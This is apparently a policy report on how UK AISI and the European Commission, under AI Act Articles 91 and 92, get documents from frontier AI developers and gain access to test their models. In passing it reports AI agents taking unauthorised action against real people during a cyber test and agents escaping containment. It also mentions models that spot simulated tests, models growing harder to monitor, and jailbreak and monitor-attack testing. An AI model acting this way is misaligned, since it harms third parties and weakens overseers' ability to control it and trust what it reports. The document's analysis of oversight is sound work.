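Technical skill is part of what a developer gets from UK AISI in return for access to its models. The institute has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it can compare a new model with several years of older ones. It spent five months building Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But a developer can hire good testers elsewhere. Isaac and Larter name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside organisations that test Google DeepMind's models. A company that dropped UK AISI would lose useful comparisons but could otherwise manage without it.

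Developers would find the institute's feedback harder to give up. Its staff look for jailbreaks and work with the developers to fix them. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes how the time staff needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The developers did much of the work behind that increase themselves. Still, a company would rather learn about a vulnerability from the institute than from a criminal. In 2026 the institute also began attacking the internal monitors that companies use to watch their own models, which it could hardly do without the companies' help. Developers are not required to act on the institute's findings.

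Classified knowledge is the one thing private testers can't easily match. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the security design of Zero Energy, and the centre presumably knows things about hostile states' hackers that no company does. A developer with no other government to turn to would find this help hard to refuse, but American developers can get similar help from the NSA through CAISI.

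Secure facilities mainly remove a reason for developers to refuse access, rather than giving them a reason to grant it. UK AISI damaged its own case for being secure in July 2026. It was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in configurations that customers can't buy. OpenAI says the institute had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers and turned on live internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of these actions.

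CyberScoop reports that OpenAI responded by promising to review its rules for outside testers, including how it handles their requests for internet access. This is reasonable, but it also shows that OpenAI sets the terms. The institute has since tightened its security, and it ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet off. But OpenAI can refuse if the institute one day needs live internet access to answer an important question.

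Reputation is the easiest of these to overrate. A company that calls itself responsible looks bad for turning away a respected public tester only if people find out and it has no good excuse. In September 2026, the White House gave OpenAI and Anthropic such an excuse by asking them to hold new models back from UK AISI. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico's report, says the companies had to choose between withholding models from the institute and displeasing the White House.

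Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to a group of American organisations. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before release.

The British government had foreseen this danger in April, when DSIT's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI* argued that the country should concentrate on a few strengths "so crucial that we can never be cut out" and counted UK AISI among the country's most influential institutions. In September the institute was as skilled and well connected as it had been in the spring, but it still missed a leading model.

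By mid-October the White House had reportedly withdrawn its request, and UK AISI was testing the latest American models again. IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the UK government announced plans for stronger protection against AI threats at the same time, but that Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that they contained "no obligation on AI developers". Unless Parliament passes an inspection power like the one ministers have since proposed, the next American request to hold back a model could again stop UK AISI from testing it.

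## Requesting documents and answers under EU law

The European Commission has had a legal power over AI companies since 2 August 2026, while British ministers have only proposed one. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. It can fine a provider that refuses or gives a false answer. Within a month of gaining this power, the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies.

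### Documents that should already exist

The easiest documents to request are those the Act already requires providers to write. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It must also write guidance for companies that build products on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation or the guidance unless their models pose systemic risk.

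Article 55 sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. A company can hardly meet them without producing test results, risk assessments and incident records, which the Commission can also request.

Providers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the documentation requirements, according to Wilson Sonsini. Until then, a provider may lawfully have no documentation for an older model.

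Companies that signed the Code of Practice have also agreed to send the AI Office two kinds of safety document, described in the code's safety and security chapter. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models. The first document is a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company will test for, the level of risk it will not accept, and what it will do if a model reaches that level. The second is a report on each model, with the test results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. This report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office should therefore have a signatory's main safety documents before it requests anything, and can use Article 91 to ask about whatever they leave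 out.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta did not sign, so the AI Office probably has to ask it for more information.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the Commission, in its guidelines, promises signatories more trust and tells other providers to expect more requests, in more detail. This policy concerns how the Commission will use its power. Article 91 itself applies to signatories and non-signatories in the same terms, and OpenAI and Anthropic both received questions in 2026 despite having signed.

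### What counts as "necessary"

The Commission can also ask for "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance", so it can put questions to a company as well as collect existing documents. For example, a provider might have to list every incident in a given period, even if nobody had compiled such a list before.

However, the Commission can only ask questions that help it check compliance with a duty in the Act, whereas UK AISI can study a model's hacking ability simply because the government wants to know about it. The Commission can easily justify asking about hacking ability when a model has systemic risk, because the provider has to assess and reduce those risks, and almost anything about the model's dangerous abilities is relevant to whether it has done so. The same question about a small translation model would be hard to justify.

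The EU's courts have long interpreted the word "necessary" in competition cases, where the Commission demands information from companies it suspects of, for example, fixing prices. The courts have read the word fairly generously. The Commission needs reasonable grounds to think the information will help it decide whether a company broke the law, but it must also state the purpose of its request clearly. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a request to the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the Commission had described its purpose too vaguely. AI companies would probably use the same argument against a request for everything about a model.

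Requests can also start with the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Commission can request information if the panel gives good reasons and access to the information is "necessary and proportionate" for the panel's tasks, which include warning of systemic risks. The panel may therefore be able to look into a danger before anyone suspects a breach.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use Article 91 to make a company run a new test. The article covers only documents and information, and a company that has never measured something has no information about it to supply. But if Article 55 required the test, the company's admission that it never ran it would be evidence of a breach.

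### From dialogue to reply

Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the procedure can begin with an optional "structured dialogue" between the AI Office and the provider. The article does not specify how long the dialogue should last or what the provider must reveal in it. The provider is required to supply information only once the Commission sends a request.

The AI Office has held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025, when it could not yet compel anyone to answer. In its published Q&A, the European Commission describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and adds that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". It is not clear whether the AI Office treats them as the structured dialogue in Article 91. Either way, a European evaluator with a legal power starts much as a British or American one does, by asking for voluntary cooperation,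 but the company knows that a legal demand can follow.

When the Commission sends a request, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, and set a deadline. It must also warn the provider of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act sets no minimum or maximum time for a reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains detailed rules for model evaluations and for cases that may end in a fine, but none for Article 91 requests, so the Commission chooses the deadline each time.

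The provider or its representative must then reply. A company based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there, which gives the Commission a local contact. Lawyers can also answer for the company, but it remains "fully responsible", and can still be fined, if what they supply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

In competition cases, companies can refuse to answer a question if the answer would amount to admitting that they broke the law, but they must still hand over existing documents. Article 91 doesn't mention this right. A provider would probably claim it anyway if the Commission asked, say, why it had released a model that failed its own safety test.

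### Fines for silence and false answers

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The ceiling is therefore €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion, and €15 million, or 7.5% of turnover, for a company with a turnover of €200 million. The 3% figure exceeds €15 million once turnover passes €500 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, a fast-growing company faces a lower ceiling than its current sales would suggest.

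The 3% ceiling on fines is the same for ignoring a request, giving a false answer, refusing access to a model, and breaking the Act's main safety rules. Christoph mistakenly gives a lower ceiling, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore requests or deny access. Article 101(1) covers both, listing failures to supply information at point (b) and refusals of access at point (d). The lower figures match Article 99(5), which Mondaq describes as the penalty for misleading national authorities or the bodies that certify AI systems, and Christoph may have taken them from there.

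The mistake matters because a lower maximum fine for withholding documents would have given companies a reason to hide evidence. A company with a turnover of €40 billion would have risked at most €400 million by refusing to hand over a damaging document, but up to €1.2 billion if the document proved a serious breach. Under the actual rule, the maximum fine for refusing is no lower than the maximum for the breach.

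The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. In setting the amount, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If a provider gets a case closed by giving misleading information, the Commission may reopen it.

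These powers have gaps. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which accumulate for as long as a company delays, but only where it lists the factors for setting an amount, and it doesn't clearly empower the Commission to impose them. Article 91 also doesn't let officials enter a company's offices or interview its staff. Mondaq describes such a power for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, including those built by the developer of the underlying model. ChatGPT is such a system, so the AI Office may be able to inspect OpenAI's premises when investigating ChatGPT, but not just to get documents about the underlying model.

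### The requests of August 2026

The Commission sent its first requests in the week of 24 August. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed this in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to Monday 24 August. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*, and Mondaq may have taken its date from the post.

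Accounts also differ on what the Commission asked these companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and training. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters that the requests mainly covered copyright and the safety and security of models. According to Virkkunen's interview, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but only a smaller group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about safety and security.

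The Commission sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers did not get the safety questions because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. A company that talks to the AI Office early may therefore avoid a formal request.

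The safety questions covered three areas:

- How does the company protect its models, both physically and against hackers? Virkkunen wanted to know how it would stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model.
- How much access does the company give outside evaluators, and what does it do with their safety recommendations?
- How does the company monitor the use of a model after release?

Answers to the questions about outside evaluators could reveal more than the Commission needs. UK AISI and the American centre both test unreleased models on terms that the public can't read, and a full answer from OpenAI or Anthropic might describe that access. If the company argued that its agreements with those governments prevented it from answering fully, the Commission would have to decide whether to insist on seeing the terms.

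The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its requests. By mid-October, the press was naming OpenAI and Anthropic, as in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the agents that had escaped that summer. The AI Office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient, according to a summary of the Euronews report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

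In October, the press was probably reporting the August requests again, now with names attached, although some of the coverage reads as if the Commission had sent a new round. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* describes the requests as an investigation launched on the advice of the scientific panel, which had met on 9 October. But the subjects Virkkunen listed in October were the same as in August, and when she went through the sequence for Portuguese journalists on 9 November, she mentioned only the August requests and a set of questions from the previous Friday. She also spoke of investigations as something the Commission could still open.

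By then all the companies had replied and the AI Office was studying the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission has not published the replies, so outsiders can't tell how complete they were. Reading them properly takes skilled staff, and Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most capable models as small.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent the new questions to OpenAI and Anthropic only. Both had already reported incidents to the office, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen complained that the reports did not give her staff the overall picture, so the office asked how many incidents had happened, which of them had affected Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the office also asked about reports that the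 newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the questions were formal Article 91 requests.

### What "simple" means

According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its August requests "Simple request for information". Lawyers would recognise the phrase from competition law, which the law firm Orrick (2024) also used as a guide to the Commission's investigative powers under the AI Act.

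In competition cases, the Commission can ask a company for information by simple request or by decision. A company can ignore a simple request without being fined, but any answer it gives must not be misleading. A decision requires the company to answer in full and on time, though the company can challenge the decision in court. The Commission usually starts with a simple request and moves to a decision if the company doesn't cooperate.

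Article 91 provides for only one kind of request, and its consequences are much closer to those of a decision:

| | Competition law: simple request | Competition law: decision | AI Act: Article 91 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for silence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for a misleading answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine for an incomplete answer | No | Yes | Yes |
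| Maximum fine | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Daily penalties for delay | No | Yes | No clear power |

The AI Act distinguishes simple requests from decisions when the AI Office investigates AI systems, but the August requests went to model providers.

The title may just be a habit carried over from competition cases, but it may also describe how the Commission intends to behave. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, but sending one would make a fine easier to defend in court. A company fined for ignoring a single "simple" request could argue that the title misled it about its duty to reply, and the court might well reduce or cancel the fine. Ignoring the request would still have been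 risky, because Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Every company replied, so no court has had to decide the point.

### What a document can prove

Documents are good evidence of what a company did and what it knew. Suppose a company commits in its safety framework not to release a model above a certain level of hacking ability without extra safeguards. If the company then reports that a model is above that level and lists no extra safeguards, the AI Office has a strong case without running any tests. Documents can also reveal things that testing can't, such as what data the company used, how much computing power it used for training, and whether managers overruled an employee who objected to a release. UK AISI can learn these things only if a developer chooses to share them.

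Documents and answers are much weaker evidence of what the model can do. A test result in a model report depends on how hard the company tried to get the model's best performance. If OpenAI had limited its test runs to four hours, it could have truthfully reported that GPT-6.2 Astra failed on UK AISI's Zero Energy range. The Commission could have fined OpenAI for lying about such a test, but this report would have been true. The Commission could ask how long the runs lasted, but only if it knew that run length might affect the result.

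A company's ignorance, which Virkkunen had complained about to ECO, is harder to deal with. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing could send the AI Office an incomplete list of incidents that it sincerely believed to be complete. The Commission could fine it for the omissions only if it had been negligent. A company that barely monitored its agents probably was, especially since the Act requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents. A company that monitored its agents well but still missed an escape might not be fined, and the AI Office still wouldn't know about the escape. If the newest models really are harder to monitor, companies will miss more incidents this way.

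In November several organisations, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the letter argues that the EU needs to be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Article 91 only partly meets this need, because the AI Office can request the records behind a claim but the same company supplies them.

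etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, says that the Commission does not want to rely only on what providers tell it and is building secure environments where it can test their most advanced models itself.

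## Requiring access to the model under EU law

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission have a model tested instead of relying on what the provider reports. The AI Office runs the evaluation, and the Commission can order the provider to give the office's staff or outside experts access to the model. A provider that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that withholds documents. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power.

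### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model on two grounds. The first applies to any general-purpose model. The Office may test the model to check whether its provider has complied with the Act, but only if "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient".

An answer can be true and complete but still insufficient. For example, if a company truthfully reported that its model failed a hacking test but had stopped every run too early, the report would probably still justify an evaluation.

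The wording also means that the AI Office must first request information under Article 91. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered could not justify an evaluation on this ground, even if the office found them insufficient, because the companies had not supplied them under that article. Their replies to the August requests do count as information supplied under Article 91. If the questions of 6 November were informal, the office might have to repeat them formally before it could use a poor answer to justify an evaluation.

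The second ground is to investigate systemic risks "at Union level", which roughly means large-scale harm in the EU from the abilities of the most advanced models. It covers only models in the systemic-risk class. The AI Office doesn't need to suspect a breach or request information first, so this is the quicker way to test a model's hacking ability.

An investigation on this ground can follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel can issue one when it has reason to suspect a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, and must explain why. Under the panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, the AI Office should provide a secure channel for alerts and the evidence behind them. But Article 92 mentions alerts only as an example, so the office could also act on an incident report or a newspaper story.

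The panel has 60 members, appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. At least 80% must come from countries in the EU, the European Economic Area or the European Free Trade Association. The panel also advises on methods for evaluating models, according to the European Commission. The Commission has not announced any qualified alert.

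### From consultation to access

Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which has a representative from each member state, but it doesn't have to follow the Board's view. The Board met on 18 November 2026 and expects to meet next in early March, according to Uuk. Article 92 doesn't require a meeting, so the office could presumably consult the members in writing if an evaluation were too urgent to wait for the next one.

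The AI Office may then hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. This step is optional, but skipping it could be a mistake, because the Commission has to specify the access it wants and, without the dialogue, may not know about every version of the model.

The European Commission then requests access. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline, and mention the fines for failing to comply. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the Commission adopted in July 2026, the request takes the form of a decision, which must specify the conditions of access and the technical means, tools and components the provider must make available. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to the Future of Life Institute's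 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Because the Commission orders access through a formal decision, the provider can normally ask the EU's General Court to annul it. The case doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders it, so the provider would usually have to give access while the case was pending. The Commission can also order access before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, so an access decision doesn't amount to an accusation.

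The deadline has no minimum or maximum length. The provider must meet it and also give access "without undue delay", so it should not wait until the last day if it is ready earlier. Before the deadline passes, the provider can ask for more time, with reasons, and the Commission must consider whether a delay would harm the investigation. American and British evaluators have no deadline to enforce, so they can only repeat their requests.

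### What the Commission can ask for

Article 92 names only APIs and source code, and otherwise refers to unspecified technical means. The implementing regulation gives a much longer list of forms of access, shown below, but doesn't define them, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

| Form of access | What an evaluator could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send tasks and read the answers, as a customer does |
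| Internal access | Use the model versions and tools that the company's staff use |
| Source code | Read how the filters and other software around the model work |
| Weights | Run the model on other computers or train it further |
| Hosting infrastructure | See what the company's servers are running and how it protects them |
| System state | Observe and change what is happening inside the system during a run |

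The last of these could help when a model detects signs of a simulation, as GPT-6 Astra did in UK AISI's tests. An evaluator who can alter the model's internal states might be able to make it less likely to treat the task as a simulation, then repeat the task. The techniques for doing this are still crude, but nobody outside the company can try them on a closed model without this access.

The Commission can also demand "all levels of access granted to employees", and it is not limited to that. In most companies only a few engineers can access the weights, and the phrase includes their access as well as the average employee's.

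The draft implementing regulation, open for comment from 12 March to 9 April, covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The Commission kept all three in the final text.

One limit is that the access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". To measure how well a model hacks, evaluators mostly need to give it tasks and watch what it does, which they can do through an API. The Commission would struggle to justify taking a copy of the weights for that purpose alone. It would have a better case for taking them if it wanted to train the model further to draw out its best performance, or to find out whether a provider had hidden an ability.

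The list does not include a version of the model with the safeguards off, though for many tests this is the most important thing to get. The Commission could rely on two other parts of the text to obtain one. If the provider's own researchers use such a version, it falls within employee access. The provider must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation, and a model's refusal to attempt a hacking task is an obvious constraint on a test of hacking. The same rule should cover query limits and automatic bans on accounts that send suspicious requests.

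The position is less clear if the company has no version of the model without safeguards. Switching off a separate filter is easy, but removing refusals that the company trained into the model takes more training. The regulation refers to access to the model and its components, and the company could argue that it has no duty to build a new version for the Commission. The Commission might then have to ask for enough access to do the training itself.

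### Turning off the logs

The Commission may require a provider to disable any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. A provider could use such logs to train its next model on the test questions, or to work out which breach the AI Office suspects before the office has finished collecting evidence.

But companies also use logs to notice when an agent does something it shouldn't, as some did when UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. If the AI Office ran a similar test with the provider's logging off, it would have to do all the monitoring itself. The safest arrangement is probably for the Commission to keep its own complete logs and leave on any alarm that doesn't reveal the questions. This is compatible with the regulation, which allows the Commission to disable logging only to the extent necessary.

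### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can invite applications, choose from its own standing list of approved experts, or buy the work under the EU's procurement rules. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which would save time in an emergency.

When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. These include contracts with the provider's competitors, since an expert who works for one company may have reason to judge another harshly.

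The Commission is to consider these factors, but they do not automatically exclude an evaluator. If it excluded everyone with a recent contract, it would lose much of the available skill, because many of the people with the most practice at testing advanced models gained it by working for the companies. Apollo Research, for example, tests models for Google DeepMind. Christoph describes the pool of evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

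Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security throughout the appointment. A provider can object to an expert in writing but has no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. It may also do so if the expert's circumstances change enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to protect confidential information.

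The AI Office has begun to work out what makes a good evaluator. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system is meant mainly for judging the outside evaluators that providers use to meet their own duties, but the Commission could hardly appoint an evaluator under Article 92 who scored badly on it.

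### A worked example: testing a model's hacking ability

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a reply) and throughput (the amount of text the system processes per second). Without such requirements, a provider could comply with an access decision and still make the evaluation impossible.

If the AI Office wanted to measure how well an advanced model can hack, it might run each of 200 tasks ten times, because a model may fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, compared with 10% in a single run. Each run may use 5 million tokens, counting those the model reads and those it writes.

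- Total: 200 tasks × 10 runs × 5 million tokens = 10 billion tokens
- Time: 14 days = 1,209,600 seconds
- Throughput: 10 billion ÷ 1,209,600 = about 8,300 tokens a second

A run that uses 60 tokens a second takes about 23 hours to use its 5 million. To finish in 14 days, the AI Office would need to keep nearly 140 runs going at once, continuously. If the provider offered an ordinary account capped at 500 tokens a second, the evaluation would take more than seven months, and the provider would probably have released a newer model by then.

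Latency matters because an agent has to see the result of one command before it chooses the next. If a run has 300 steps and the provider's system adds a minute to each, the run takes five hours longer, no matter how many other runs happen in parallel.

An access decision for this test might contain the following terms:

- **Ground and purpose:** an investigation of systemic risk under Article 92(1)(b), to measure the model's hacking ability and how far its safeguards limit that ability, with the reasons for suspecting a risk.
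- **Versions:** the model that EU customers use, and a version with its hacking refusals and filters off. Both come with their reasoning traces.
- **Performance:** at least 8,300 tokens a second on average for the safeguards-off version, room for 140 runs at once, and a maximum delay before each reply.
- **Conditions:** no caps on use, no automatic account bans, and no logging of the content of the tests.
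- **Time limit:** access ready within ten working days, then kept open for 14 days without interruption.
- **Fines:** a statement of the fines for failing to give access.

These terms still leave little margin. If repairs like those o1 needed in 2024 took the first three days, the AI Office would need about 10,500 tokens a second for the remaining 11 days. Testing the safeguards on the ordinary version would require more capacity.

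Five million tokens may also be too few for the hardest tasks. Giving every run the 100 million tokens that UK AISI allowed Claude Mythos Preview would require about 165,000 tokens a second, which a provider could reasonably call excessive. Adding five difficult tasks with the larger budget would raise the required rate only to about 12,400 tokens a second. The AI Office therefore has to know roughly how it will run the test before the Commission writes the decision. If its estimate is too low, it may need a second decision.

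The implementing regulation has no rule on who pays for the computing. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a test using 10 billion tokens would cost $100,000. That is a small sum for a leading developer or the Commission, so finding people who can design and supervise the test is likely to be harder than paying for the computing.

### Staff and test environments

In July 2026, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. A month earlier, Virkkunen had given the European Parliament similar figures and said most of the safety staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

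Reports conflict on whether the AI Office is already gaining staff. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was already adding 38 people to the office. Soares reported the day before that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account is more specific about the procedure and is probably correct.

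Even if the office gained 38 more people, not all of them would run tests, because it also has to read companies' safety reports, follow up incidents and supervise AI systems. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate its limited resources on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems clearly right for evaluations under Article 92, since one serious hacking evaluation could occupy a good part of the safety team for weeks.

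The AI Office also needs a safe place to test models, and a good simulated network can take months to build, as UK AISI's Zero Energy did. According to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Commission will invite bids to establish an EU evaluation capacity that covers cybersecurity and supports the AI Office's work as a regulator, and expects it to operate in 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will build a separate secure platform, but it is meant to help operators in sectors such as energy and finance learn to use AI safely.

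According to etailment, the Commission is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about its own test environments, but it would not say which model versions it might test there.

The AI Office has appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford University as its lead scientific adviser, whose subjects include model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Abate is a professor of verification and control, and his research includes systems with partly random behaviour, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. That research is relevant to AI agents, which may behave differently each time they attempt a task. But he is one adviser, and the office still needs engineers to build and run the tests.

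The AI Office also still has basic questions about deeper access. On 27 November the European Commission invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over a long period. The AI Office wants to know how long such evaluations should last, which records evaluators should see, who should settle disputes over their scope, and what they may publish.

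Embedded evaluators would have access to the company's employees, which the implementing regulation doesn't clearly provide. It lets the Commission demand the same access to a model as employees have, but it doesn't mention access to the employees themselves. An evaluator who has the weights but no one to explain the company's software could waste much of a 14-day evaluation getting the model to run.

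In November, Finland and Estonia called for an independent ability to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that Hungary has proposed a team of EU experts who could take part while companies are still developing and testing their models. The Commission was already facing criticism in early October over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

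### No known access decision

No public source up to 4 December 2026 reports an access decision under Article 92. Mätzler, writing on 2 December, describes the start of enforcement in terms of requests for information. Uuk summarises a November open letter in which The Future Society and others urge EU leaders to ensure full enforcement by following up those requests with evaluations and, if necessary, stronger measures. They would have had little reason to ask for evaluations if they knew that one had begun. Uuk's account of the Board's November meeting doesn't include a consultation about testing a particular model either.

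This evidence is good but not conclusive, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to announce an access decision, and the Commission and the provider might both prefer not to publicize one.

ENISA, an EU body, gained access to an advanced model in September, when it began testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The access followed months of negotiation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). It did not result from an Article 92 decision. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, and nobody has said that its tests are part of an investigation under the Act.

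The Commission had practical reasons to wait. It was still studying companies' replies in November, and its new evaluation capacity was not due until 2027. It may also want to avoid an early court case over whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. Some lawyers dispute that it does, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission may not need a decision if companies agree to give access. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary", and a provider that expects an order has a reason to offer access first, while it can still negotiate the terms.

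## Which models a power reaches, and the Mythos case

The Commission can order access only to models that the AI Act covers, and a developer that doesn't offer a model in Europe can argue that the Act doesn't cover that model. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of mostly American organisations. No EU body could test a Mythos model until five months later, and by then Anthropic had a newer one that the EU didn't get.

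### When the Act's duties begin

Most duties on model providers begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Under Article 3, that means making the model available there for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity". The company doesn't have to charge for it or have an office in Europe. An American developer that gives one business in Lisbon free API access to a model has probably placed it on the market.

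The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these terms. The Commission bases its enforcement on them, but they don't bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

In the guidelines, the Commission counts everything that a company builds from one large pre-training run (the first and usually biggest stage of training) as the same model. An early checkpoint, a version with the safeguards off and next year's upgrade are therefore one model if they come from the same run. If the company sells one of them in Europe, the Commission can argue that it may test the others.

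Companies also have to tell the Commission about their largest models early. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will cross it. A large computing cluster can get there quickly. With 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the sum is:

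10^25 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 250,000 seconds, or about 69 hours

The Commission therefore expects companies to estimate the total before they start the run, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold.

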